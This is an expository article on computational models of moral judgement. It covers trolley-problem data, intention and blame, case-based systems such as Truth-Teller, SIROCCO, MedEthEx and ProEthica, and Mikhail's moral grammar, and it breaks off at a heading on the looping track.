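# Computational models of moral judgement: dilemmas, intention and blame

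## What a model of moral judgement has to explain

A computational model of moral judgement is an explicit account of how a person gets from the facts of a case to a verdict such as "that was permissible", "that was wrong" or "she is to blame". Psychologists build such models to explain why people judge as they do. AI researchers share that aim, and some also want machines that can make or predict the same judgements. Both groups take many of their test cases from moral philosophy, and the best known of these involve a runaway trolley.

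### The Bystander and Footbridge cases

In the Bystander case, a trolley is heading for five people. Someone standing at a switch can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the Footbridge case, the trolley again threatens five people, but the only way to save them is to push a large man off a bridge into its path, which will kill him. Philippa Foot introduced the trolley case to philosophy in 1967, and Judith Jarvis Thomson later developed the variants that psychologists now use.

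In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) presented versions of both cases to volunteers on a website. Of these volunteers, 89% judged it permissible to turn the train and 11% judged it permissible to push the man. One person dies and five survive in both cases, so a model that only counts deaths must judge the two acts alike. A flat rule against killing also fails to distinguish them, since it forbids both. People must therefore be using some further fact about how the death comes about.

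One candidate is the difference between a means and a side effect. A means is an event the agent brings about in order to reach the goal, while a side effect is an event the agent foresees but that plays no part in reaching it. One test is whether the plan would still work if the one person were absent. In the Bystander case it would, without killing anyone, because the trolley would roll down an empty track, but the plan in the Footbridge case depends on that person. Under the doctrine of double effect, a principle from moral philosophy, causing a harm as a side effect can be permissible where causing the same harm as a means or an end is not. The good must still outweigh the harm, so the doctrine would not excuse turning a trolley away from one person and onto five.

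The two cases also differ in that only pushing involves bodily contact, and the push exposes the man to a new threat, whereas the switch redirects an existing one. Hauser and colleagues therefore added a more closely matched pair, in which the agent throws a switch both times. In one story, the body of a man on the side track stops the train. In the other, a heavy object stops it, and the man happens to be standing in front. When the man was a means, 56% called the act permissible, compared with 72% when his death was a side effect. The distinction therefore has an effect of its own, but this 16-point gap is much smaller than the original 78-point gap. A model based only on means and side effects would leave most of the original difference unexplained, and it would also have to explain why a majority accepted the harm even as a means.

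The ordering of the cases is more stable than the absolute numbers. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports answers from 70,000 people to the Bystander case, the Footbridge case and a loop case like the one in which the man's body stops the train. Averaged over countries, 81% endorsed the sacrifice in the Bystander case, 72% in the loop and 51% on the footbridge. The order was the same in every country, but 51% is far above 11%. The question was different (what the man "should" do, not whether the act was permissible), and the sample was self-selected. By the researchers' estimate, about a third of it were young, college-educated men. It seems reasonable to require that a model get the ordering right and to be less strict about the exact percentages.

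### Permissible, wrong, blameworthy

Malle's review *Moral Judgments* (2021) sorts moral judgements into four kinds: evaluations (good or bad), norm judgements, wrongness judgements and blame judgements. A norm is a community's shared standard for what one should or should not do in a given setting. Trolley studies usually collect permissibility judgements, which are norm judgements that people typically make about an intentional act nobody has performed yet. A wrongness judgement classifies an intentional act that someone has already performed as a violation. Blame is directed at a person, comes in degrees, and extends to things that nobody intended.

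These verdicts differ in a careless accident. *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) describes two men, Hal and Peter, who drink at the same bar and drive home drunk on icy roads. Hal hits a tree, while Peter hits and kills a girl. It would be odd to ask whether Peter was permitted to hit her, since he never chose to. Both men chose to drive drunk, which was impermissible, and their behaviour seems equally wrong. Yet in Massachusetts at the time, Hal could expect a $250 fine and Peter at least two and a half years in prison, and giving Peter only Hal's fine doesn't seem right either.

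Cushman tested this with short stories that varied three facts independently: whether the agent believed the act would cause harm, whether she wanted the harm, and whether it happened. In one story, Jenny welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding, and the partner's hand either burns or doesn't. Separate groups rated how wrong the behaviour was, how permissible it was, how much blame the agent deserved, and how much punishment she deserved. The table shows the share of the variation in average ratings that each fact accounted for.

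| Judgement | Belief | Desire | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissibility | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

The actual outcome has little effect on judgements of wrongness and permissibility, but a considerable effect on judgements of blame and punishment. People even gave a little blame to agents who had neither expected nor wanted the harm.

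It is less clear whether permissibility and wrongness are separate judgements. The top two rows of the table are almost identical, but Malle reports a study in which 65% of one group called it permissible to turn the switch. If "morally wrong" meant "not permissible", about 35% of a second group should have called the act wrong, and 49% did. Other studies found no separation. Malle suspects their method, because they asked about acts already performed and used rating scales for what people tend to treat as a yes-or-no matter, but he says nobody has run the comparison that would settle it. The special role of outcomes in blame is better supported, and a recent review by Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, still concludes that people weight outcomes and what the agent had in mind differently depending on whether they are judging wrongness, blame or punishment. A modeller therefore has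 to say which judgement the model is about. A model that fits permissibility ratings well may do badly on blame, which is a defect only if its author claimed that it covered both.

### What makes a model computational

Roughly, a model is computational if someone who didn't build it could run it. It takes a description of the case in a fixed format and follows a stated procedure to produce a verdict that can be compared with people's answers. "People follow their gut" meets none of these requirements, since it gives no verdict on a case nobody has tested yet.

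*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018), for example, uses data from Moral Machine, a website that shows each visitor 13 dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one group or another. The input is a list of numbers recording which characters would live or die. The procedure converts that list into values on a few more abstract moral dimensions and weighs them against each other. The output is a choice between the two groups.

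A model's input may already contain part of the judgement that the model is meant to explain. Suppose a researcher labels a death "means" by hand and then runs a program that forbids harm as a means. The program may match people's verdicts very well, but it does not explain how people work out that the death is a means, which could be most of the problem. The need to explain such steps may be one reason there are fewer models of judgement than of decision. Bello and Malle, in *Computational Approaches to Morality* (2023), attribute the shortage partly to the other abilities that judging someone draws on, such as reasoning about causes, about what would have happened otherwise, and about other minds.

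Models also differ in how much of the mind they claim to describe. David Marr, who studied vision, distinguished three levels at which one can understand any information-processing task. If the task is adding two numbers, the top level is what the system computes, which is their sum. The middle level is the procedure, such as carrying digits in columns or counting on from the larger number. The bottom level is the hardware, such as transistors, beads or neurons. Many procedures can produce the same sum, and each can run on different kinds of hardware.

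Mikhail (2007), in *Universal moral grammar*, works mainly at the top level, arguing that a good theory will often depend more on the problem the mind has to solve than on the neural machinery that solves it. This is a sensible place to start, but permissibility ratings can't distinguish between two procedures that give the same verdict on every case. Evidence about the procedure has to come from other measures, such as how long a judgement takes or which facts people ask for first. Malle's review reports that people can make blame judgements in about 1.6 seconds, and that when they look for information they usually ask about causes before intentions.

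### How researchers test a model

The most common test is to collect ratings from people and the model for the same stories and check whether they correlate, meaning that the stories people rate high are also the ones the model rates high. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) does this item by item, for permissibility and for whether the agent intended the harm. Correlation is a fairly weak test, because a model whose ratings were all two points harsher than people's would still correlate perfectly with them. If the stories are very similar, a high correlation may also reflect just one obvious difference between them.

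Predicting new cases is a harder test than reproducing known ones. A model with enough adjustable parts can reproduce almost any set of answers it has been fitted to, so it should be judged on answers that its builder held back. Much published evidence does not meet this standard. *Learning Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility and Blame* (2018), for example, compares its model's decisions in 30 trolley-like contexts with the average answers in a small survey, and finds them generally similar. The comparison was meant to show how well the model represents those participants' preferences, which is a weaker result than showing that it would work on a different set of dilemmas.

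A researcher can also ask whether a simpler model would do as well. If counting deaths predicts the ratings just as accurately, then distinguishing means from side effects adds nothing to the predictions, at least on those cases. The researcher can compare the model with a more flexible one too. Moral Machine has gathered roughly forty million decisions, by the count in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), enough to train a neural network with no built-in theory and see how predictable people are. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) used such a network to find where a simple, readable model went wrong. Adding a principle that favours humans over animals improved the simple model's predictions overall but worsened them for dilemmas that set criminals against animals. The model needed a separate term for criminals, because participants did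 not protect them as they did other people. The researchers warn that this kind of search can pick up chance patterns in the data, so its findings need a fresh test.

### Describing and justifying

A model that fits the Moral Machine data has to give criminals less protection than other humans, but that doesn't show that criminals deserve less. In *Modern Moral Psychology*, Malle and Robbins distinguish two uses of the term "moral psychology": a branch of philosophy, often concerned with how people should judge, and an empirical study of the mechanisms by which they do judge. The computational models described here belong to the empirical study, so they should be tested against the judgements people actually make, including mistaken ones.

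Moral theories are easily confused with psychological hypotheses because the same principles appear in both. Consequentialism, on which only outcomes count, and deontology, on which acts must also conform to rules or rights, are theories of what is right, but psychologists also use them as hypotheses about how people judge. The doctrine of double effect is used in both ways too. It could accurately describe what people compute and still be a bad guide to conduct, or it could be a good guide that hardly anyone follows. Even when people's verdicts closely match those of a theory, this does not show that they hold it. *Moral judgments and intuitions* points out that the trolley results are consistent with deontology, while brain imaging suggests that emotion may be driving the judgements that look deontological. Researchers cannot simply ask people for their principles either, since most participants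 in the study by Hauser and colleagues could not give a justification that accounted for their own pattern of answers.

### Where the main models come from

Much of this work draws on two older ideas. Fritz Heider, in *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations* (1958), described levels at which people hold someone responsible. At the crudest level, a person is responsible for anything connected with them. The next levels narrow this to what they caused, then to what they could have foreseen, then to what they intended. At the last level, people also consider whether circumstances justified or forced the intention. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), compared the sense of justice to a native speaker's sense of grammar. Speakers can tell at once that a sentence is malformed but usually can't state the rule it breaks.

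John Mikhail, a legal scholar, took up Rawls's comparison and asked what rules people must unconsciously know to judge as they do. His answer is a moral grammar, which derives verdicts on the trolley cases from a structured description of the act.

The psychologist Bertram Malle and his colleagues proposed a model of what people need to find out, and in what order, before they decide how much someone is to blame. In this model, once people notice that something bad happened, they first determine whether an agent caused it, since "social perceivers blame people, not physics" (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2012).

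In *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2011), the computer scientist Bruce McLaren asks the more practical question of how machines could support people in ethical reasoning, or even replace them. His two programs work from cases. One compares pairs of dilemmas about telling the truth, and the other retrieves past cases and principles that bear on a new problem.

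## Reasoning from earlier cases: McLaren's Truth-Teller and SIROCCO

McLaren's two programs use case-based reasoning, solving a new problem by retrieving earlier cases and comparing them with it. Truth-Teller, which he built with Kevin Ashley, compares dilemmas about honesty. Ashley had already modelled how lawyers argue from precedent. SIROCCO retrieves past cases and principles from engineering ethics. Both programs deal with identifying the relevant facts, a stage of moral judgement that trolley studies mostly skip because the writer of a trolley story has already picked them out.

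### Why McLaren and Ashley turned to casuistry

It is difficult for a computer to deduce verdicts from moral principles alone. Suppose one principle tells engineers to protect the public and another tells them to keep their clients' secrets. Neither specifies how large a crack in a client's wall must be before it endangers the public, or how serious the danger must be to justify revealing a secret. Words like "endanger" are open-textured, meaning that no definition settles in advance which facts fall under them. McLaren's *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* adds that philosophers do not agree on which moral theory to use, and that every theory needs simplifying assumptions before a computer can use it.

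Casuistry reasons from particular cases. *Case Repositories* (2023), a proposal to use cases to align AI systems, traces the name to theologians and lawyers of the 14th to 17th centuries, who examined the circumstances of a case rather than strictly applying a theory. Some modern scholars rejected the practice because people could use it to manipulate others, but medical ethicists revived it in the 1980s.

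McLaren and Ashley (1995), in *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER*, drew on a procedure by one of these ethicists, Carson Strong. The reasoner first identifies the principles and professional duties that bear on a problem and the courses of action open to the person, then lists the morally relevant ways in which cases of this type can differ. For each course of action, the reasoner finds a paradigm case, real or invented, in which that action would be justified. Finally, the reasoner decides which paradigm the present case is closest to.

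Most of the difficulty is in that last step. Finding the closest paradigm means noticing which reasons two cases share and judging whether a shared reason counts for more in one case than in the other. Truth-Teller automates this kind of comparison but not the rest of Strong's procedure.

### How Truth-Teller compares two dilemmas

McLaren and Ashley illustrate the program with two cases, one about a lawyer and one about a baseball coach. Victor is a young lawyer running his own business, and a client needs a complex transaction of a kind he has never handled. He must decide whether to tell the client about his inexperience. Terry coaches a Little League team and discovers halfway through the season that his star player, Sammie, is three months over the age limit. He must decide whether to ignore this.

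Someone first has to code each story as a network, because the program cannot read the stories itself. The network records who might tell the truth, who would hear it, who else it would affect and how these people are related. The coder chooses from about 80 kinds of relationship. The network also lists the possible actions and the reasons for each.

Victor has four reasons to tell the truth: his client's right to information as a consumer, the client's right to know about a professional's inexperience, the chance of sparing the client future harm, and goodwill that might benefit Victor later. His two reasons for silence are money and professional status. Terry can tell the truth to set the children an example of honesty and to uphold the rules for the other teams. He can keep silent to preserve his team's competitive advantage and to spare Sammie distress.

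Every reason also has a place in a hierarchy. The four general reasons at the top are fairness, veracity, producing benefit and avoiding harm. McLaren and Ashley based these four on the philosopher Sissela Bok's book about lying.

In the first phase, alignment, the program matches the reasons in one case with those in the other. Victor's reasons about disclosure differ from Terry's reason about the rules of a game, but all fall under fairness, so the program links them at that level. Setting an example for children has no counterpart in Victor's case, so the program marks it as a difference.

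The second phase, qualification, attaches tags that show how much weight a reason carries. These are the tags for two of the linked fairness reasons:

| Tag | Victor: disclose his inexperience | Terry: uphold the rules |
|---|---|---|
| How critical the consequences are | Average | Average |
| Duty expected in the relationship | High | Average |
| Trust expected in the relationship | High | Average |
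| Supported by an ethical principle | Yes | Yes |
| Altruistic | Yes | Yes |

The high ratings for duty and trust come from the relationship between a professional adviser and a client. A coach's relationship with the players on other teams would not normally involve as much of either.

The program then needs a rule for deciding which reason is stronger. Reason X is stronger than reason Y if X is more critical. X is also stronger if it beats Y on at least one of the other four tags and loses to Y on none of them. Writing c for criticality and q for any of the other tags:

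X is stronger than Y if c(X) > c(Y), or if q(X) ≥ q(Y) for every q and q(X) > q(Y) for at least one q.

The second condition presumably applies only when Y is not the more critical reason, since otherwise two reasons could each be stronger than the other. Victor's fairness reason is stronger than Terry's because it ranks higher on duty and trust and the two are equal on everything else. If one reason involved more trust and the other were more altruistic, with criticality equal, neither would be stronger. The program cannot weigh trust against altruism, though people seem to do this all the time.

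The program also tags whole actions. Both of Terry's reasons for telling the truth are supported by principles, such as "the rules of a game should be followed", but Victor's hope of future goodwill is not, so the program marks truth-telling as fully principled only for Terry.

The third phase, marshalling, selects what to include in the comparison. The program first assigns the pair of dilemmas to one of five types. Two dilemmas may be comparable because they share reasons on both sides or because both have critical consequences. They may share reasons on only one side. They may also be incomparable, either because none of their reasons match or because the stakes are too different. Victor's and Terry's dilemmas share general reasons on both sides, fairness for telling the truth and benefit for keeping silent. For pairs like this, the program selects the similarities first, then the differences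 that favour telling the truth in each case. It uses the fairness link twice, as a reason the cases share and as a reason that is stronger in Victor's case.

In the last phase, interpretation, the program turns its selection into English sentences. The text on Victor and Terry describes their dilemmas as similar, then gives arguments that each has the stronger basis for honesty. The argument for Victor is what he owes his client. The arguments for Terry are that children may learn from his example, that he would probably gain little by staying silent, and that his reasons for honesty are all principled and all altruistic. The program does not count these points, four for Terry and one for Victor, or decide whose basis is stronger overall.

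The program produces a different kind of text when it compares Victor's dilemma with Josh's. A murderer asks Josh where the murderer's ex-wife lives, and she is Josh's neighbour. Because her life depends on the answer, the program classes the two dilemmas as incomparable. It begins with the difference in stakes and does not try to work out whether Victor or Josh has the better case for honesty. McLaren and Ashley call this sensitivity to context.

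### What the ethicists thought of Truth-Teller

McLaren and Ashley asked five ethicists to grade the program's texts from 1 to 10, as they would grade short answers by undergraduates, and to ignore clumsy wording. In the first experiment, the ethicists read twenty comparisons that the program had written for randomly selected pairs of cases, mixed with two texts written by a graduate student in medical ethics and a law professor. The ethicists knew that some texts had human authors but not how many or which. In the second experiment, they graded five program texts as a set, each comparing Victor with someone else.

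| Texts | Reasonableness | Completeness | Context sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty by the program | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Two by people | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| Five by the program, all about Victor | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

The human texts scored higher on average, but there were only two of them and their marks differed widely. One received the highest marks of all, 9 for reasonableness and 8.8 for each of the other two qualities. Given the averages, the other must have received about 7.4, 6.6 and 6.8, and two of the program's texts scored higher than that on all three. McLaren and Ashley acknowledge that two human texts are too few, and that nobody compared people and the program on the same pairs of cases. They thought a stricter comparison was premature because the test was meant mainly to find faults. They also suspect that the marks rose in the second experiment partly because five comparisons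 with the same case made it easier to see what the program was doing.

The judges were not entirely independent either, since they included Strong, whose procedure had helped inspire the work, but they still found weaknesses. Several complained that the program never considers hypotheticals, such as how Terry's problem would change if Sammie were three years over age. They also questioned some of its more abstract matches. One ethicist doubted that gaining professional status and making money belong together just because both produce a benefit. McLaren and Ashley suggest that the hierarchy may need finer categories, or that people comparing dilemmas usually look for exact matches between reasons.

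If people do look for exact matches, aligning cases by general reasons would be a poor account of human thinking, even if the resulting text is sensible. The experiments could not settle whether they do, because the ethicists graded the quality of the answers and nobody recorded how people compare such cases. The results support the fairly modest claim that the program's categories are good enough to produce comparisons that experts find mostly reasonable.

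### How SIROCCO uses the facts of past decisions

Truth-Teller represents only whether a reason is supported by a principle. McLaren's next program, SIROCCO (System for Intelligent Retrieval of Operationalized Cases and Codes), focused on principles and how experts apply them. Its material comes from the National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States, whose Board of Ethical Review publishes opinions on difficult cases. Each opinion sets out the facts, cites sections of the society's code and often earlier cases, and reaches a conclusion.

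McLaren (2003) argues in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics* that these opinions offer a way to deal with open texture. An intensional definition of a principle would state the conditions under which it applies, but McLaren considers it difficult, if not impossible, to state them precisely enough for deduction. An extensional definition lists instances, and the Board adds one each time it explains that a section of the code applies because of certain facts. McLaren uses the term "operationalisations" for the ways experts tie a principle to facts, including applying a section to particular events and stating that one section overrides another in the circumstances.

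For example, in a case that the Board considered in 1990, tenants sued the owner of their building over defects that made it less pleasant to live in. The owner's lawyer hired an engineer, who found structural faults that the lawsuit did not mention and that put the tenants in immediate danger. The lawyer told him to keep the faults confidential, and he did. The Board decided that his silence was unethical, because his duty to protect the public came before his duty to his client.

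To give SIROCCO a new case like this, a coder first rewrites it in a restricted vocabulary of actors, actions and events, listing the facts in chronological order. The order matters because an engineer who promises confidentiality and then discovers a danger has a different problem from one who knows of the danger and promises anyway. The coder also marks the fact whose ethics are in question, here the engineer's silence. The survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) calls this format the Ethics Transcription Language. The stored cases use an extended version that can also record the Board's citations and operationalisations.

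The program then searches its stored cases in two stages. The first quickly finds past cases that contain similar kinds of facts, such as an engineer discovering a hazard or a client demanding secrecy, without checking who did what to whom. The second takes the most promising of these and tries to match them to the new case in detail, pairing actor with actor and event with event while keeping the events in order. Doing this for every stored case would be too slow.

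Finally, the program uses the operationalisations attached to the matched cases. Suppose the Board once tied the section on public safety to two facts, that an engineer discovered a hazard and that he told nobody who was at risk. If the new case contains counterparts of both, SIROCCO may suggest the same section. It can suggest a past case in a similar way. The output is a list of code sections and cases for a person to consider, with information that may help in applying them.

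All of this depends on consistent coding, since two people could describe the same events in different terms and get different results. *Case Representation, Acquisition, and Retrieval in SIROCCO* (McLaren and Ashley, 1999) describes a web tool that helps coders to be consistent. It also reports an experiment that tested how sensitive the first retrieval stage was to small variations in the description of a case.

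McLaren's main test was an ablation experiment, in which a researcher removes one component of a system and checks what gets worse. He compared SIROCCO with a version that did not use operationalisations. The full program was better at predicting which principles and past cases were relevant to new problems. It also did better than a full-text retrieval program, which searches the wording of documents and has no information about how the Board connected principles with facts.

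The ablation is the more informative result because the two versions of SIROCCO shared the same coded facts, so the operationalisations should account for the difference between them. The full-text program differed from SIROCCO in several ways at once, and it had not received the same amount of human labour. Both tests judged relevance by what the Board had cited, so retrieving a useful precedent that the Board overlooked would have counted as a mistake. The experiments show that an expert's links between principles and facts carry information about later cases, but not that engineers or ethicists recall cases in two stages.

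### Why neither program gives a verdict

McLaren intended Truth-Teller and SIROCCO to help people think, not to decide for them. He could easily have made either program decide, by having Truth-Teller count its arguments and SIROCCO copy the conclusion of the closest past case. But in a 2006 article he wrote that reaching an ethical decision is ultimately a person's obligation. In his view, having a program propose decisions would mean oversimplifying that obligation and assuming that there is a best form of ethical reasoning. He planned to use one of the programs as the basis of a computer tutor for ethics students.

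This is a reasonable position on what computers should do, but it limits what the programs can explain about people. Someone in Victor's position who sees arguments on both sides still decides, and neither program models that step. Researchers also can't test the programs against permissibility ratings, because the programs don't produce any.

Other researchers have used cases in programs that do choose. MoralDM, by Morteza Dehghani, Kenneth Forbus and colleagues at Northwestern University, is meant to reproduce people's choices in psychology experiments. It takes dilemmas written in simplified English. In one, a convoy is carrying food to a refugee camp. Sending it to a larger camp instead would save a thousand people, but a hundred in the first camp would die. One part of MoralDM applies rules. If the dilemma involves a protected value, something people refuse to trade for other benefits,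 the rules favour leaving things as they are. Otherwise they favour the better outcome.

The other part of MoralDM reasons by structural analogy, which means matching two situations by the relations within them rather than by their subject matter. In another dilemma, opening a dam would save twenty species of fish and wipe out two others downstream. The convoy dilemma involves refugees instead of fish, but in both a single act saves many and destroys a few. If MoralDM already has an answer to the dam problem, it can make the corresponding choice for the convoy, which is useful when the rules lack the information they need. SIROCCO's second stage does similar matching but uses the match to offer suggestions to a person, while MoralDM uses it to make the decision itself. MoralDM's answers therefore depend heavily on which solved cases it has and whose answers they contain. If people with a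 different protected value had supplied the solutions, the same analogy could lead to the opposite choice.

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, use cases in a third way. On their website, Machine Ethics, they describe collecting cases on which ethicists agree, identifying the duties at stake, deriving a principle that balances the duties when they conflict, and building that principle into a system. The system can then apply the principle without referring back to the cases.

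Their 2006 program MedEthEx addresses whether a health worker should accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try to change the patient's mind. The input rates each option on three duties: to do good, to avoid harm and to respect the patient's autonomy. Ratings are whole numbers from −2, a serious violation, to +2, full satisfaction. The program searches for a rule that gives the ethicists' answer in every training case. Under the rule it found, the worker should challenge the refusal if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either violate the duty to avoid harm or seriously violate the duty to do good. A later program, GenEth, helps ethicists derive similar principles in other fields.

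The Andersons' approach conflicts less than it seems to with McLaren's view that nobody can define principles precisely enough for deduction, because MedEthEx handles one narrow type of dilemma and receives its facts as numbers. If a patient refuses an antibiotic out of an irrational fear of medicine, the rule is easy to apply once someone has entered the refusal as "not fully autonomous". Deciding whether fear makes a refusal less than autonomous is the open-textured part, and a person has done it before the program starts. Unlike MoralDM's designers, the Andersons want a principle that ethicists can defend, whether or not patients and nurses actually judge by it. *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* describes how trying to build ethical machines improved the Andersons' own understanding of ethics.

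### ProEthica: language models as coders

Truth-Teller, SIROCCO and MedEthEx all need people to turn stories into a format that a program can use. In ProEthica, Christopher Rauch and Rosina Weber at Drexel University have given much of this work to language models, AI systems trained to predict text. ProEthica uses the same Board of Ethical Review opinions as SIROCCO and builds directly on McLaren's idea of defining principles through cases. The language models extract and organise information for people to use.

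*ProEthica* (Rauch and Weber, 2026) divides a case into nine kinds of component: roles, principles, obligations, states, resources, actions, events, capabilities and constraints. An ontology, a set of formal definitions of these terms, restricts what the language model may extract. The model goes through the text three times. The first pass covers the setting (roles, states and resources), the second covers what people must, may or can do, and the third covers what happened and in what order.

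They demonstrate the process on a case that the Board decided about an engineer's use of AI, where it produced more than 130 items. The first pass extracted 4 roles, 16 states (among them that the engineer lacked competence in AI) and 29 resources, such as sections of the code. The second extracted 74 principles, obligations, constraints and capabilities, and the third extracted 10 actions and events with 18 relations between them. A user checked each pass, and edited five definitions, approved three new categories and adjusted one causal chain. People still help with the coding, but they mostly correct a draft instead of writing every entry.

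The system then looks for conflicts, such as one between the pressure to deliver on time and the duty to check the AI's work, and lists alternatives that the engineer did not pursue, including hiring a specialist. It also compares the case with similar precedents, of which there are 23 in this example. Like McLaren, Rauch (*Precedent-Based Professional Role Ethics for AI Decision Analysis*, 2025) intends the system to help professionals decide, not replace their judgement.

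For retrieval, ProEthica turns each component into a separate embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. A user can therefore see whether two cases matched on their principles, their roles or something else. Rauch and Weber (2027), in *Component-Aware Case Retrieval for Professional Ethics with Ontology-Constrained LLM Extraction*, tested whether this finds the precedents that the Board had cited. Across 119 cases, their structured methods recovered cited precedents at 3 to 8 times the rate expected by chance and did better than embedding whole sections of the opinions.

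A multiple of chance is hard to interpret without knowing the chance rate. Suppose the system lists ten of the 118 other cases. A random list would include about 8% of the precedents that the Board cited, so 3 to 8 times chance would mean finding between a quarter and two thirds of them. A committee would find such a list useful but would still miss many precedents if it relied on the list alone. The comparison with section embeddings is more informative, because embeddings also capture similarity of meaning and would be harder to beat than the full-text search that McLaren used. It suggests that breaking a case into morally relevant parts still helps when a computer does most of the analysis.

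New cases may be harder because a decided case comes with the Board's own analysis, which names code sections and explains why they matter, whereas a committee facing a new problem has only the facts. A test that used the facts alone would show how much the system depends on the Board's reasoning. In the second of the two studies in Rauch's (2026) dissertation, *A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation*, people with engineering training judged each of ProEthica's five ways of presenting a case helpful. That is encouraging, but a presentation can seem helpful and still leave out a conflict that the Board would have noticed.

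## Mikhail's moral grammar: from the description of an act to a verdict

A person has to code a case before SIROCCO or MedEthEx can handle it. John Mikhail's theory concerns how people do this kind of coding in their own heads. On his account, someone who reads a trolley story unconsciously converts it into a diagram of the act, then reaches a verdict by applying a few short rules that resemble those of criminal and tort law. Most of the processing happens in the conversion.

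### What the story leaves out

The Footbridge story describes a man, a bridge and a trolley, but readers infer for themselves that the man objects to the push, that his body serves as a means, and that pushing him is a battery, the legal term for harmful or offensive contact with someone who has not consented. Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke (1998), in *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar*, therefore compare judging an act to judging a sentence. "The chicken is ready to eat" has two meanings because a listener can take the chicken as either the eater or the meal. They argue that a permissibility judgement likewise depends on how the mind represents the act, and that superficial features of the wording don't determine it.

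One of the twelve trolley stories Mikhail later wrote shows how much readers add to what they are told. The agent throws a man out of the path of a train, which injures him but saves his life. Mikhail counts this as permissible, and few people would disagree, even though the agent throws a man without asking him, as in the Footbridge case. The obvious difference is that readers presume this man would accept an injury that saves his life, although neither story mentions consent.

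Almost any theory can accept that readers add something to the description of an act. Even if emotion drives their judgements, they must first work out that there is something to be upset about. *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy* (Hauser, Young and Cushman, 2008) puts the general idea in terms of a moral faculty that produces judgements from the causes and consequences of actions. Mikhail's claim is more specific and therefore easier to test. He holds that what readers add has roughly the form of a lawyer's analysis of the act.

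### From the story to an act tree

Mikhail's diagram is an act tree, an idea that comes mainly from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. His *A Theory of Human Action* (1970) analyses how people do one thing by doing another. For example, someone lights a room by flipping a switch, and flips the switch by moving a finger. She may also wake the dog by lighting the room, but waking it doesn't help her see. An act tree arranges these descriptions so that the means lead up to the end, like a trunk, and the side effects branch off.

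The reader builds the tree in stages, starting with when each event happens. Mikhail (2017), in *Machine Learning and Human Cognition*, times events from the agent's main movement, at t(0). In the Bystander case, the agent throws the switch at t(0), the train turns at t(+n), it hits the man on the side track at t(+n+o), and he dies at t(+n+o+p), where n, o and p are unspecified lengths of time.

The reader then works out what causes what, partly by breaking verbs into simpler parts. "She killed him" becomes "she did something that caused him to die". Throwing the switch causes the train to turn, and the turn causes it to miss the five people and hit the man.

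A few simple principles then mark effects as good or bad. A person's death is bad, and preventing something bad is good. A reader can infer these values from the events alone, without words like "tragic" or "fortunately".

To assign intentions, the reader presumes that the agent is aiming at the good effect and would rather avoid the bad one, unless there is evidence otherwise. Saving the five is therefore the end, and the reader can sort everything else the agent brings about into means and side effects. How people infer intentions when the evidence contradicts this presumption is a separate problem.

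Finally, the reader assigns some of these events to legal categories. Making a train hit a man is a battery, because it is harmful contact he has not consented to, and making it kill him is a homicide. The reader adds these labels to the events in the tree. The table shows the finished trees for both cases, as Mikhail draws them.

| Place in the tree | Bystander | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Throwing the switch, t(0); turning the train, t(+n) | Touching the man, t(−m); throwing him, t(0); causing the train to hit him, t(+n). All three are batteries |
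| End | Preventing the train from killing the five, t(+n) | Preventing the train from killing the five, t(+n+o) |
| Side effects | Causing the train to hit the man, a battery, t(+n+o); homicide, t(+n+o+p) | Homicide, t(+n+p) |

The man's death is a side effect in both trees. Even in the Footbridge case, the plan needs only his body to stop the train, and would work just as well if he survived. This is a problem for any version of double effect that covers only deaths, because the agent could say that he never intended to kill anyone. Mikhail avoids the problem by treating battery as a prohibited act in its own right. The battery here is the train hitting the man, which the agent can't deny he needed for his plan.

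### The rules and the two verdicts

Mikhail's deontic rules, which state what a person may, must or must not do, apply to the finished tree. One forbids battery and another forbids homicide, whether the agent causes the contact or death on purpose or merely knows that it will happen. The rescue principle forbids failing to prevent a death or other serious harm if the agent can prevent it without doing something prohibited or running an unreasonable risk. Anything that no rule forbids is permissible.

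The principle of double effect provides an exception to the prohibitions. In Mikhail's version, an otherwise prohibited act with both good and bad effects may be permissible if it meets all of these conditions:

- The agent does not intend the prohibited act itself, either as an end or as a means.
- The agent intends the good effects and does not intend the bad ones.
- The good effects outweigh the bad ones.
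- The agent has no morally better alternative.

In the tree, let T be the set of means and ends, P the set of batteries and homicides, and B the set of bad effects. The two conditions about intention require that T contain the good effects and share no members with P or B. The other two conditions compare the act's total good with its total harm, and the act itself with its alternatives.

In the Bystander case, the agent knowingly commits battery and homicide, so both prohibitions apply unless the principle of double effect permits her act. The battery, the homicide and the man's death are all side effects of what she intends, which is to save the five. Five lives outweigh one, and the story describes no better way to save the five. All the conditions of double effect are therefore met, and the verdict is "permissible".

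In the Footbridge case, five lives still outweigh one and there is still no better alternative. But the means include three batteries, so the exception does not apply and the act is "impermissible" under the prohibition of battery. The rescue principle doesn't require the agent to push the man either, because it never requires rescue by prohibited means.

Changing the facts about the side track changes the verdict as one would expect. With five people on the side track and one on the main track, turning the train would do more harm than good. If the agent could also send the train down an empty third track, killing the one man would no longer be the best option. If nobody stood on the side track, turning the train would involve no battery, and the rescue principle would forbid doing nothing. Mikhail's twelve stories include such variations.

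### The looping track

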